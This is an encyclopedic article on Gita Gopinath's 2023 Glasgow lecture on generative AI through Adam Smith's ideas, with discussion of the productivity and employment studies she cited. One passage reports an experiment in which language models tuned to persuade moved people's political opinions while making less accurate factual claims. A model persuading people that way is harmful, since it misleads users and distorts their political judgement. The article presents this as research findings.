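# Gita Gopinath's Glasgow lecture "The Power and Perils of the Artificial Hand" (June 2023)

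## The lecture of June 2023 and the question it asked

"The Power and Perils of the 'Artificial Hand'" is a lecture that the economist Gita Gopinath gave at the University of Glasgow on 5 June 2023, during the university's celebrations of Adam Smith's 300th birthday. Gopinath was then First Deputy Managing Director, the second-highest post, at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to member countries in difficulty. Her subject was generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. She asked how Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher whom many call the father of economics, would have responded to it. She thought he would have been reluctant to hold the technology back because it promised a large gain in output. But she thought he would also have worried about its likely effects on workers and on the bonds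 between people, and might well have accepted regulation.

Gopinath's warning that AI could turn an ordinary recession into a deep crisis comes from a different speech, *Crisis Amplifier?* (IMF, 2024), which she gave in Geneva on 30 May 2024.

### The speaker and the occasion

Gopinath came to AI from international macroeconomics. Her curriculum vitae, Gopinath (2026), lists a Princeton doctorate in 2001, a first post at the University of Chicago and a move to Harvard in 2005. The journal articles it lists are mostly about exchange rates, capital flows, government debt and the currencies in which countries price their trade. None is about automation, so the lecture had to rely on other people's studies for figures on jobs and output. She became the IMF's chief economist in January 2019, the first woman in that post according to the Harvard Gazette's *Gita Gopinath returns to economics faculty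 after historic IMF leadership*, and First Deputy Managing Director in January 2022. Her duties in the second job included representing the Fund at the G7 and G20, the two main groups of large economies. She was therefore a regular participant in their meetings when she called for international rules on AI in Glasgow, although an abridged text of the lecture, Millennium Post's *Powers and perils of AI*, carries a note that the views are personal.

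She left the IMF in August 2025 and returned to Harvard. Her Harvard University profile, *Gita Gopinath*, lists her as Gregory and Ania Coffey Professor of Economics, professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and founding director of the Global Economics Lab, a research group that studies AI among other subjects. She was still launching the lab when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed her for the September 2026 episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler, *Gita Gopinath on Trade, Currencies, and Economic Transformation*. Among other topics, they discussed whether AI would ease the burden of debt or cause stagflation (stagnant output with rising prices).

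The lecture fell on the first day of Tercentenary Week, which ran from 5 to 10 June. Smith's exact date of birth is unknown, but he was baptised on 5 June 1723 by the calendar then in use, and the University of Glasgow (2023), where he had been a student, timed the week to match. Gopinath's talk was the first in a series funded by the Hunter Foundation, the charity of the Scottish entrepreneur Sir Tom Hunter. The event listing, University of Glasgow's *Gita Gopinath*, describes the series as being about what Smith would say on the state of globalisation, a subject she extended to include artificial intelligence. She spoke in the Bute Hall, with a second audience online, and the university gave her an honorary doctorate.

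After the lecture, Kirsty Wark, a presenter of the BBC programme *Newsnight*, interviewed Gopinath on stage. According to the Economics Observatory's *Adam Smith*, they discussed globalisation and international cooperation as well as AI, and the audience also asked questions. That evening the university posted one line from the conversation, "What we need is another enlightenment!", without naming the speaker. The post appears in the University of Glasgow's *The Power and Perils of the "Artificial Hand"*.

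Over 1,500 people took part in the week, according to Kilfoyle's *A summer of Adam Smith*, and they heard quite different interpretations of Smith. The economist Deirdre McCloskey presented him as the first true liberal. Angus Deaton, a Nobel laureate in economics, asked whether Smith's economics shared the blame for the failings of American capitalism, and traced much of the trouble to later economists who had misrepresented him. What Smith would have thought therefore depends on how one interprets him. Gopinath drew on both his major books, which she had described beforehand to Glasgow West End Today as "a useful lens" for economic and ethical questions.

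### Smith's two books

Smith published *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* in 1759 and *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. The earlier book is about how people come to judge right and wrong and to restrain themselves. It starts from sympathy, which for Smith was the capacity to imagine oneself in another's place and share that person's feelings, joy as well as pain. People who can do this also sense how their own conduct looks from outside, and they learn to moderate it. The later book is about what makes a nation rich. As Gopinath reads him, Smith held that a nation's wealth consists in how well its people live, and that they live better when each of them produces more. Economists now call output per worker, or per hour worked, productivity. One of Smith's main explanations for its growth was the division of labour, the splitting of a job into narrow tasks so that the same number of workers produce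 more goods.

The invisible hand is Smith's image for the way people pursuing their own gain can serve the public good without intending to. A baker who wants an income, for example, ends up feeding the neighbourhood. Smith used the phrase once in each of the two books, and twentieth-century economists turned it into a general statement about free markets. Gopinath adapts it to "artificial hand", her name for AI as a new force in the economy. She uses it as a label more than as a theory, and the likeness is loose, because the invisible hand emerges from many people's separate choices, whereas particular companies build and own AI. The two phrases are easy to mix up. In the University of Glasgow account, Smith is wary of stifling the "invisible hand" of AI, but the text in Millennium Post reads "artificial hand".

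The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith (1723–1790)* finds in Smith a blueprint for a society that looks after its least well-off members. It rejects as a caricature the view, common among readers who know only the invisible hand, that he championed markets left alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy* instead stresses his confidence in the judgement of ordinary people and his resistance to philosophers and policy-makers who would put their own "systems" in its place. This makes Gopinath's question harder, because such a Smith might distrust a machine that makes judgements on people's behalf and be just as wary of the officials who propose to regulate it.

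### AI in June 2023

Gopinath spoke about six months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The next morning, Prakash (2023) wrote in *The IMF's No. 2 official says experts were wrong* that the boom in such tools was "pushing people to make wild predictions" about work. There was also a newer, darker worry, which the lecture took up.

On 30 May, six days before the lecture, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most eminent researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses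 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. Gopinath cited the same number but, a little loosely, called them all "AI industry leaders"; the list also included university professors, some of them specialists in pandemics or climate.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was kept short because a long menu of proposals would have diluted its message. The single sentence also let people sign even if they disagreed about what the danger was and what to do about it. The statement is therefore good evidence that many experts were worried in the spring of 2023, but rather weak evidence for any particular account of how a catastrophe would happen. Roose also reported the sceptics' view that the technology was too immature to threaten humanity and that biased or incorrect answers were a more pressing problem.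 Gopinath raised both kinds of concern.

### The argument in order

Gopinath opened *The Power and Perils of the "Artificial Hand"* by comparing the present with Adam Smith's time. *The Wealth of Nations* came out in the year James Watt unveiled his steam engine, when new machines were starting to change work and nobody could yet tell what they would do. She said generative AI had brought the world to a similar point, and asked what Smith, if he were living now, would make of "this new 'artificial hand'". Near the end she conceded that Smith could hardly have foreseen the world that industrialisation produced, which makes him an awkward guide to a second technological upheaval.

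Gopinath first considered how AI might raise output. Productivity growth around the world had been slowing for more than a decade, and she said AI might reverse this by automating some mental tasks and creating new, more productive tasks for people. She cited a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-service agents by 14 per cent, and a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could add 7 per cent to world output over a decade. She called gains on that scale far from certain, but on grounds of efficiency alone, she thought it "probably safe to say" that Adam Smith would not want to stifle AI.

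The second of those two ways, the creation of new tasks, matters because if AI automates old tasks and no new ones appear, output can rise while the people who did the old work are worse off. Gopinath took up this possibility, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had warned that AI might replace jobs without creating better ones. Earlier automation had already caused job polarisation, the loss of middle-skill jobs that leaves employment clustered in high-paid and low-paid work. AI might have a different effect. Some studies suggested that it would push down wages at the top, and others that firms would employ more junior staff and fewer middle and senior managers. That would narrow the gap between the two clusters, but by lowering the upper one. She also said there was no guarantee that the winners' gains would be large enough to compensate the losers. She was more confident here about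 what Smith would have thought, saying that the prospect of widespread job losses and social upheaval "would surely have troubled him".

She then moved from workers to firms. One company dominated the market for the chips best suited to AI (she did not name it, but Nvidia fits the description), and large models needed quantities of data and computing power that few could afford. *The Power and Perils of the "Artificial Hand"* (Gopinath, 2023) says that a handful of large corporations still held most of the capability, despite efforts to share AI software openly. The lecture then turns from describing AI to arguing for intervention. The usual case for the invisible hand is that sellers must serve their customers well or lose them to competitors, so it weakens when customers have nowhere else to go. Smith, she suggested, "might also have realised" that markets alone would not spread the benefits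 of AI widely. Her caution seems right, because it is easier to say what would have worried Smith than what he would have wanted governments to do about it.

Gopinath said she most wanted to stress regulation. People may come to depend on the judgement of AI systems, which can reproduce the bias in their data or "hallucinate" (state falsehoods with confidence). She welcomed the European Union's draft AI Act, then discussed safety nets for displaced workers, taxes that do not favour replacing labour indiscriminately, changes to education, and coordination between countries.

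She turned to *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* only at this point, in the part of the lecture that owes most to Smith. Her argument is roughly that people keep to the rules of a society because they can imagine one another's joy and pain, and so temper their own passions. Because generative AI can now produce speech that passes for human, a person may be unable to tell whether there is anyone on the other side whose feelings they could imagine. The glue that holds society together then, in her words, "begins to disintegrate". The argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious, a question she left open. The last step is shaky, because she supported it with a warning from the historian Yuval Noah Harari that AI could use "fake intimacy" to change people's opinions, rather than with evidence that the bonds between people are loosening. She also cited the extinction statement here as a sign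 that the technology's own pioneers were uneasy.

Gopinath then connected the two books. In Smith's account, markets work because prices carry information between buyers and sellers, and manners work because people read one another's emotions. She argued that false but convincing messages could corrupt both kinds of communication, so large numbers of them would be an economic problem as well as a moral one. She saw "a good chance" that Smith would have backed rules to protect privacy and limit misinformation. She also wanted people to keep oversight of AI in medicine and critical infrastructure.

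Gopinath closed by saying that AI could prove as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution, that governments would have to balance support for innovation against oversight, and that the rules would need to be global. Many officials in 2023 would have said the same without drawing on Smith, and she did not claim to have all the answers. She observed that humans seldom give up a new technology and usually "muddle through", but said that this time they would need to "summon every ounce of our empathy and ingenuity". Empathy in this sense is close to what Smith meant by sympathy.

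## What the lecture draws from Adam Smith's books

Gopinath makes four inferences about what Smith would have thought of AI. Each starts from a view Smith held, so she could misread him or err in applying the view to AI. Her reading of Smith is mostly sound, but its application to AI is less secure, partly because Smith often qualified the same points a few lines later.

### Living standards and the invisible hand

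Gopinath first infers that Smith, who measured a nation's wealth by its people's living standards, would be wary of stifling a technology that raises productivity.

The premise holds up. The essay on Book I in Liberty Matters' *Compounding Interest* (2026), a collection for the 250th anniversary of *The Wealth of Nations*, treats output per head as fundamental to Smith's idea of wealth and the escape from hunger as the moral core of his economics. Smith named two things that decide output per head: the skill, dexterity and judgement with which people work, and the proportion of them who do useful work. A modern economist might write this as

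output per person = output per worker × share of people who work.

Smith thought output per worker mattered more than the share of people working, and Gopinath's inference uses only output per worker. With AI, the share of people working could also matter a good deal. If AI doubled what each worker produced but halved the share of people working, output per person would not change, and half of those who had been working would have no wages.

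Smith also attached a condition when he wrote that the division of labour spreads opulence to the lowest ranks "in a well-governed society". Wakatabe (2025), in *Opulence and Freedom*, likewise reads him as favouring economic development when it improves the lives of the majority. Gopinath limited her conclusion to efficiency, which is about as much as the premise supports.

This inference depends little on the invisible hand. The phrase appears once in *The Wealth of Nations*, in the Book IV chapter *Of Restraints Upon the Importation from Foreign Countries of Such Goods*. Smith describes a merchant who keeps his capital at home because it is safer there, and who puts it where it will produce the most value. The merchant wants only security and profit, yet he raises the nation's income. Smith claims only that this happens "frequently". He had used the phrase twice before, once in *The Theory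 of Moral Sentiments* for the way wealth spreads from rich to poor, and once in an essay on astronomy for the hand of Jupiter, to which superstitious people attributed natural events. Wight observes in *The Treatment of Smith's Invisible Hand* that the three uses appear unconnected on the surface.

Gopinath could have found better support in the next paragraph of the import chapter, where Smith argues that each person, in his "local situation", can judge much better than any statesman where to employ his capital. He adds that the power to make that decision for others would be most dangerous in the hands of someone with "folly and presumption enough" to think himself fit to use it. The same objection would apply to an official who decided which businesses could adopt AI, and for what.

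### Workers and monopolists

Gopinath's second inference is that Smith would have been troubled by widespread job losses and by very few companies controlling the market for AI chips and computing power. She bases this on his concern for ordinary workers and his hostility to trading monopolies. Suh's June 2023 newspaper column, *What would Adam Smith say today?*, reports that Gopinath made the link to monopoly by saying that Smith wanted an economy that worked for everyone, "not simply a chosen few", and criticised a system that gave companies exclusive rights to trade.

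Smith comes closest to the problem of displaced workers in the same import chapter. He writes that if Britain suddenly dropped its import duties, cheap foreign goods might deprive many thousands of people of their usual work, and that humanity might therefore require the change to come by "slow gradations". This supports Gopinath, but Smith goes on to argue that the disorder would probably be much smaller than people imagined. He points out that at the end of the last war the army and navy had discharged more than 100,000 men at once. They found other work, and as far as he could learn, wages fell only for merchant seamen. His remedy was to let displaced workers move as freely as those soldiers could, by abolishing the guilds' privileges, the apprenticeship statute and the law of settlements, under which a poor man could be removed from a place where he had gone to look for work.

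The comparison with soldiers depends on there being other trades for people to enter, which Smith could take for granted. Acemoglu doubts that AI will leave enough such work, and *The Wealth of Nations* contains no answer to that doubt.

Smith also worried about how some jobs affect the people who stay in them. *Education of Workers*, an extract from Book V, argues that people's daily work forms their minds. Someone who spends a lifetime on a few simple operations never has to solve a problem, so he loses the habit of thinking, and with it the capacity for rational conversation, tender feeling and sound judgement about private duties or public affairs. Smith expected this to happen to most working people unless the government made some effort to prevent it. He proposed a small school in every parish, cheap enough for a labourer's child. The public would pay only part of the schoolmaster's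 income, because Smith thought a master who drew most of it from public funds would soon grow careless.

According to Suh, Gopinath said that AI could take over routine, repetitive tasks and leave people more time to create and solve problems. By Smith's reasoning in the passage, that would be a clear gain, because repetition dulls the mind. The same reasoning counts against AI if it does the thinking and people only approve its output. Although Smith says in Book V that narrow work makes men stupid, in Book I he describes how it made a boy an inventor. The Book I essay in Liberty Matters retells the story of the boy, who worked a valve on an early steam engine and tied a string to it so that it would open and shut without him and he could go and play.

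Smith's text supports Gopinath's view of monopoly. *On the promises and perils of Smithian growth* (Miller, 2023) quotes his remark that dealers, meaning employers who live by profit, always have an interest in widening the market and narrowing the competition. A wider market may benefit the public, but narrower competition lets dealers levy "an absurd tax" on everyone else. Smith's main example, the East India Company, had its monopoly from the state, which could take it away. A remedy is harder to find for AI, because the leading maker of AI chips has no such charter to revoke.

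Miller, an economist at the University of Warwick, also points out that large scale can make production cheaper and competition impossible. Modern theory shows that competitive markets are efficient under certain conditions, but they may be unable to reach some efficient outcomes when average costs keep falling as output grows. In Miller's illustration, a firm that produced the efficient quantity at the competitive price would make a loss. Large AI models seem to fit this case, because they cost a great deal to train but comparatively little to supply to one more user. Breaking up their makers might restore competition but lose some of the efficiency for which Smith would have welcomed AI.

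In his paragraph on dealers, Smith also warned regulators that any new commercial law dealers propose "ought always to be listened to with great precaution". He would presumably have said the same of AI rules that the largest AI companies recommend.

### Sympathy and machines that speak like people

The third and most original inference is that if society rests on sympathy, machines that speak like people could dissolve society by making it hard to know whether there is anyone to sympathise with.

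Smith's account of sympathy complicates this. In the opening chapter of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he explains that nobody can feel another person's feelings directly, so people imagine what they would feel in that person's situation. They can therefore sympathise with feelings the other does not have. Smith's examples include the dead, and a man who has lost his reason and laughs, unaware of his own misery. On this account, a person could also sympathise with a chatbot that feels nothing, in which case sympathy would be misdirected rather than lost.

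Gopinath's argument could be made stronger by drawing on Smith's theory that people learn to moderate their anger or grief because they want others to go along with it, which others will do only within limits. A chatbot designed to please may set almost no limits, so someone who took most of their comfort from it would have the pleasure of being understood with little pressure to moderate their feelings.

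It is less clear that society would then fall apart. Smith says in *The theory of moral sentiments* that society can survive "without beneficence", though not very comfortably, but that widespread injustice must destroy it. He compares kindness to the ornament of a building and justice to its main pillar. Sympathy is different from kindness, and it can still be the glue because justice depends on it too. Smith explains that harmful acts deserve punishment because they arouse resentment in onlookers, who feel it on the victim's behalf. To do the damage Gopinath feared, AI would have to make people care less about wrongs done to others.

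The warning she cited from Harari is about influence. In an essay for *The Economist* in April 2023, he argued that people use language to make religions, laws and money, so a machine that masters language can influence all of them. Such a machine needs no feelings of its own to make people feel attached to it, he wrote, and it can then use this "fake intimacy" to change what they buy or how they vote, because people are more open to a friend than to an advertisement. Harari wanted the law to make AI systems disclose that they are AI.

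Harari gives a later version of his account in *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards 2024), an interview for the IMF's magazine. He says that strangers cooperate because they believe the same stories, of which money is the most successful, and that a nonhuman intelligence has now begun to produce such stories. Smith gives cooperation a rather different basis, in which people restrain themselves because they can imagine how they look to one another, without needing a shared myth. Gopinath joined the two accounts without mentioning this difference.

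Brendan McCord draws a related worry from another part of Smith's theory. Smith held that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. In *Of the Character of Virtue*, he wrote that nobody ever behaved steadily well without regard to this "great judge and arbiter of conduct". In Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator*, McCord argues that people must do this imagining themselves, because the effort trains their judgement. A person who asks a chatbot whether an act was right gets a verdict without that training. McCord is happy to let AI explain to a child why the sea is salty, but wants parents to struggle through the question of why the child may not take a friend's toy. The argument is faithful to Smith, but its examples, such as drivers who follow a map into danger, do not establish that moral judgement weakens in the same way.

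Nikodem Tomczak uses the same spectator to reach nearly the opposite view. In an article that a statistics professor describes in the Deccan Herald, he suggests that artificial moral agents might partly replace or supplement the spectator by giving people hints about how others see their actions. This reading has some basis in Smith, who thought that people learn to judge themselves from others' reactions. Whether Tomczak is right may depend on whether people treat the hint as a prompt for thought or as the answer.

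### Prices, falsehood and persuasion

Finally, Gopinath infers that AI can corrupt the information in prices, which markets depend on, and in emotional cues, which morals depend on, and that Smith would therefore probably have supported rules against misinformation.

The idea of prices as information belongs more to Friedrich Hayek than to Smith. Smith described prices as incentives. When buyers want more of a good than sellers have brought to market, its price rises, and the higher price attracts more labour and capital to making it. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned this into a theory of communication. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its users economise because the price has risen, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Smith's remarks about local judgement anticipate part of this argument, but Hayek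 completed it and used it against central planning, which makes it an awkward source for a case for regulation.

It also suggests that false messages are a greater threat to opinion than to prices. Traders have a reason to check a report about tin because they lose money if they act on a false one, but a voter who believes a false claim about immigration bears almost none of the consequences.

There is now good experimental evidence on opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain. Nineteen language models tried to change people's minds in conversation about 707 political issues, and the researchers compared the participants' opinions with those of control groups. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions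 on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that where these methods made a model more persuasive, they tended to make it less accurate.

The experiments support Gopinath's worry about information more than Harari's about intimacy. The models persuaded mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims, and tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The experiments did not test a companion that someone has talked to for months, which is the case Harari had in mind. The participants were also paid and had agreed to the conversation, so the effect could well be smaller outside an experiment.

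In the text printed by Millennium Post, Gopinath imagines Smith troubled by "hallucinating" software that spreads fake news. This conflates a model's unintended errors with the lies of people who use it for propaganda. The persuasion experiments suggest the two are linked, since tuning a model only to persuade may make it produce more falsehoods even if nobody asks for them.

Smith's own answer to false and inflammatory claims was to educate the people who hear them. He thought an instructed people was less prone to superstition and better at seeing through "the interested complaints of faction and sedition". AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Education* notes that he also wanted to require the study of science and philosophy as an antidote to fanaticism. His views therefore support schooling more than rules on misinformation. Still, education may work less well against an AI model that generates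 arguments full of plausible facts than against an eighteenth-century preacher.

### What other readers of Smith concluded

Many others have asked what Smith would make of AI. Most, including Miller, McCord, Eamonn Butler and Dambisa Moyo, did so without referring to Gopinath. Suh's column and the Deccan Herald article respond to her directly and largely with approval. The Deccan Herald article calls her reading "really speculative" but accepts that it accords with Smith's work.

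Miller cites the passage from Smith that best supports regulation, which the abridged lecture does not use. In 1772 the Ayr Bank collapsed after reckless lending, with heavy losses for the Duke of Buccleuch, whom Smith was advising. Smith later defended legal limits on banks in *The Wealth of Nations*. He conceded that these limits violated natural liberty, but said that so did the law that made builders put up party walls to stop fire spreading between houses. He thought governments should restrain a few people's liberty when it "might endanger the security of the whole society". Miller applies this to companies that race one another to build hazardous AI. The analogy is good, but Smith wanted few rules for banks. He would have forbidden very small banknotes, made banks redeem their notes on demand, and otherwise left the trade free.

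Butler, who co-founded the free-market think tank the Adam Smith Institute, starts from Smith's attack on guilds and trade restrictions. In The Spectator Australia's *What would Adam Smith make of the AI revolution?* (2026), he recommends flexible labour markets, retraining and minimal regulatory barriers, and does not mention the bank rules. Min Kyung-kuk, chairman of the Korea Hayek Society, took a similar view of markets at a forum in Seoul in June 2023. Suh reports Min as saying that people fail to appreciate a self-regulating order and judge it with imperfect knowledge, and that justice, more than self-interest, is the essence of a market economy. Min was talking about markets in general, so applying these remarks to AI goes beyond what Min said.

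The economist Dambisa Moyo, writing in the Taipei Times in 2026, comes closest to Gopinath. Moyo thinks Smith would welcome AI's productivity gains but distrust the big technology companies, and might favour stronger safety nets and heavier taxes on highly productive firms. The last point is more Moyo's guess at how Smith would have changed his mind than anything he wrote.

Craig Smith, a historian of political thought at Glasgow, doubts that using a 250-year-old book to address present problems can yield much. In an essay for Econlib, he calls the practice anachronistic, "and perhaps narcissistic". He mentions that the German newspaper *Die Zeit* went further and interviewed an AI version of Adam Smith, and its answers expressed bafflement that tariffs still existed. He argues that Adam Smith had no notion of historical inevitability and drew conclusions from the evidence in front of him.

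This seems right, and it explains why the thought experiment cannot settle policy. Butler and Miller can both cite Smith's words, because Smith would let people run their own affairs where they know them best but restrain them where a few could endanger many others. Which of the two approaches suits a given use of AI depends on how likely it is to do serious harm, how far the harm would spread and whether a rule would stop it. The right choice could easily differ between a shop's chatbot and a system that controls a power grid.

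## The studies of jobs and growth it relied on, and later measurements

Gopinath relied on one field study and one forecast for her figures on output. Her remarks about workers drew on research into firms and on estimates of exposure, which is how much of a job's work AI could do or assist with. People often misread exposure as a forecast that the job will disappear.

### The customer-service study

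The 14 per cent gain comes from a working paper by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), *Generative AI at Work*, which appeared about six weeks before the lecture. They studied a large American software company whose support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small businesses by chat. An AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had adapted one of OpenAI's language models using past conversations, and had marked the ones handled by the company's best agents so that its suggestions would resemble theirs.

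Apart from a small pilot, the company did not hand out the tool at random. Agents got it gradually, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because only two people could train them and the budget limited the number of licences. Managers sent members of the same team to different training sessions so that customers would not wait too long. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in each agent's output with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have the tool. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have overstated the tool's effect. Users solved 2.5 problems an hour, nearly 50% more than the 1.7 solved by agents who never got the tool, but they had already been solving 2.0 before they got it.

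Beginners gained most, and a November 2023 revision of the study put their improvement at 34 per cent. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 reported an average gain of 15 per cent across 5,172 agents, and a late draft of it gave about 30 per cent for the less skilled and less experienced. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Agents also seem to have learned from the tool, because they still did better than before when the software was down. The best agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well.

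Gopinath's figure has held up, but it describes one company. The researchers had no data on wages or how many people the company hired, and they pointed out that a firm could respond by taking on more novices or by building AI to replace them. The gain may not carry over even to other customer-service work. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, AI improved agents' exchanges with customers but did not make the agents better at resolving the underlying problems, and it disrupted top performers' work.

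### How Goldman Sachs arrived at 7 per cent

The forecast comes from a report that Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs published in March 2023. They started from O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up more than 900 American occupations. They judged that generative AI could handle 13 of its 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. For example, working out the interest cost of financing a new building is level 4, and analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is level 6. They assumed that AI could not automate jobs that consist largely of outdoor or physical work.

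On these assumptions, about two-thirds of US occupations were exposed to some degree, and Gopinath very probably took her figure from this estimate. In most of the exposed occupations, however, AI could do only a quarter to a half of the work. As an illustration, the economists assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the tasks. It would then replace 7 per cent of US workers, assist 63 per cent and leave 30 per cent unaffected.

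To get from tasks to growth, they assumed that assisted workers' productivity growth would rise by as much as earlier studies had found in firms that adopted AI, generally 2 to 3 percentage points a year. They also assumed that most displaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. These assumptions gave an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth a year in the United States for ten years, and 1.4 points worldwide. From this they derived a 7 per cent rise in annual world output, or almost $7 trillion.

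The last step is puzzling because 1.4 points a year would compound to about 15 per cent over a decade. The report mentions that emerging economies would probably feel the effect later, which may explain part of the difference.

There are two further reasons to treat the 7 per cent with care. The studies of AI-adopting firms covered older kinds of AI, and as Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn, such firms differ substantially from the rest, so some of their faster growth may have had other causes. Also, the forecast's decade starts when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, not in 2023. Businesses took roughly 20 years to reach that level with the electric motor and the personal computer.

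Hatzius and colleagues acknowledged the uncertainty by giving scenarios for the US boost that ranged from 0.3 to about 3 percentage points a year and by leaving the estimate out of the bank's baseline forecasts. Goldman Sachs has since said it expects a measurable effect on US output from 2027, with a boost to growth of 0.4 points by 2034. That boost would still be worth a lot of money, but it is well below the earlier estimate of 1.5 points.

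### High wages and flatter firms

The Goldman Sachs exposure figures give some support to Gopinath's suggestion that AI might push down wages at the top. The bank estimated that AI could do 44 per cent of the work in legal occupations but only 6 per cent in construction. Yet the most exposed group, at 46 per cent, was office and administrative support, where many of the middle-skill jobs are. AI could therefore both continue the old job polarisation and put pressure on well-paid professionals.

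Exposure estimates also miss differences between jobs that look alike. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, compares it with the National Economic Council, also in the White House. The two employ similar people, especially at junior level, but Council of Economic Advisers staff mostly analyse and write, which Furman thinks AI can now largely do, while National Economic Council staff run meetings and build coalitions. He reckons that AI, guided by his seniors, could have done 95 per cent of his own first job at the Council of Economic Advisers. This is his judgement about places he knows well, with almost no data behind it, but it shows why two people with the same training could fare very differently.

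The lecture's claim about flatter firms closely matches a 2022 paper by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* found that as firms invested in AI, their share of junior workers rose and their shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. According to Columbia Business School, the study used job advertisements and employment profiles, and the investing firms were looking for more educated people and for skills in data analysis, and were not displacing workers.

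This evidence covers AI before ChatGPT, when a firm that invested in it generally needed specialists to build and run it. A firm that buys a chatbot may not need them. The finding is also about shares of the workforce, so a firm could become flatter by hiring graduates or by shedding managers, which would affect workers differently.

### Acemoglu's objection and his estimate

The historical evidence for Acemoglu's warning about displaced workers is mixed. In the long run, new work has replaced the jobs lost to machines. Hatzius and colleagues cite research by David Autor and others showing that 60 per cent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But they also cite Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu asks,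 "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?", and he thinks no one knows yet.

The Goldman Sachs forecast cannot be used to refute Acemoglu, because it assumes that most displaced workers find jobs. But its growth estimate depends little on displacement. Without any displacement, the US boost would be 1.2 points a year instead of 1.5, since most of the gain comes from people who keep their jobs. So most of the forecast growth could occur even if Acemoglu is right about the workers who lose out.

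He also doubts that the growth will be large. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem. It gives the rise in total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) as the share of tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. His figures for the next ten years are

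4.6% of tasks × 14.4% cost saving ≈ 0.66%.

The first number is small because Acemoglu counted about 20 per cent of tasks as exposed, but expected AI to be profitable for firms to use in only 23 per cent of those within the decade. For the second, he took an average labour-cost saving of 27 per cent from two experiments, one of them the customer-service study that Gopinath cited, and scaled it down because labour is only part of the cost of a task. Allowing for extra investment, he expects AI to add 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to US output over ten years.

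The two forecasts differ more on how much work AI will affect than on how much it will help. A productivity gain of 2.6 percentage points a year, the median in the studies that Goldman Sachs used, makes a worker about 29 per cent more productive after ten years, which is close to Acemoglu's 27 per cent. But Goldman Sachs applies its gain to everything done by the assisted workers, who make up 63 per cent of the workforce, whereas Acemoglu applies his to 4.6 per cent of tasks.

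Neither assumption looks secure now. Acemoglu's 23 per cent came from research on the cost of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models. His formula also leaves out gains from new products or faster scientific discovery. Goldman Sachs's limit at level 4 is in doubt because Furman has built a program that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours, which is surely harder than working out the interest on a building. AI can do more than either forecast allowed for, so Acemoglu's share of tasks is probably too low. It is much less clear how far firms will reorganise work around AI, and Goldman Sachs may still be too optimistic about that.

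### Employment by the summer of 2026

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the August update of a Stanford study. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age.

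They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

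Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. This weighs against the lecture's suggestion that AI would lead firms to employ more junior staff. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier research looked at seniority within firms that invested in AI, while the payroll study looks at age within occupations. The finding is also relevant to the question the customer-service study left open. Even if AI helps novices most once they have a job, firms may decide that they need fewer of them.

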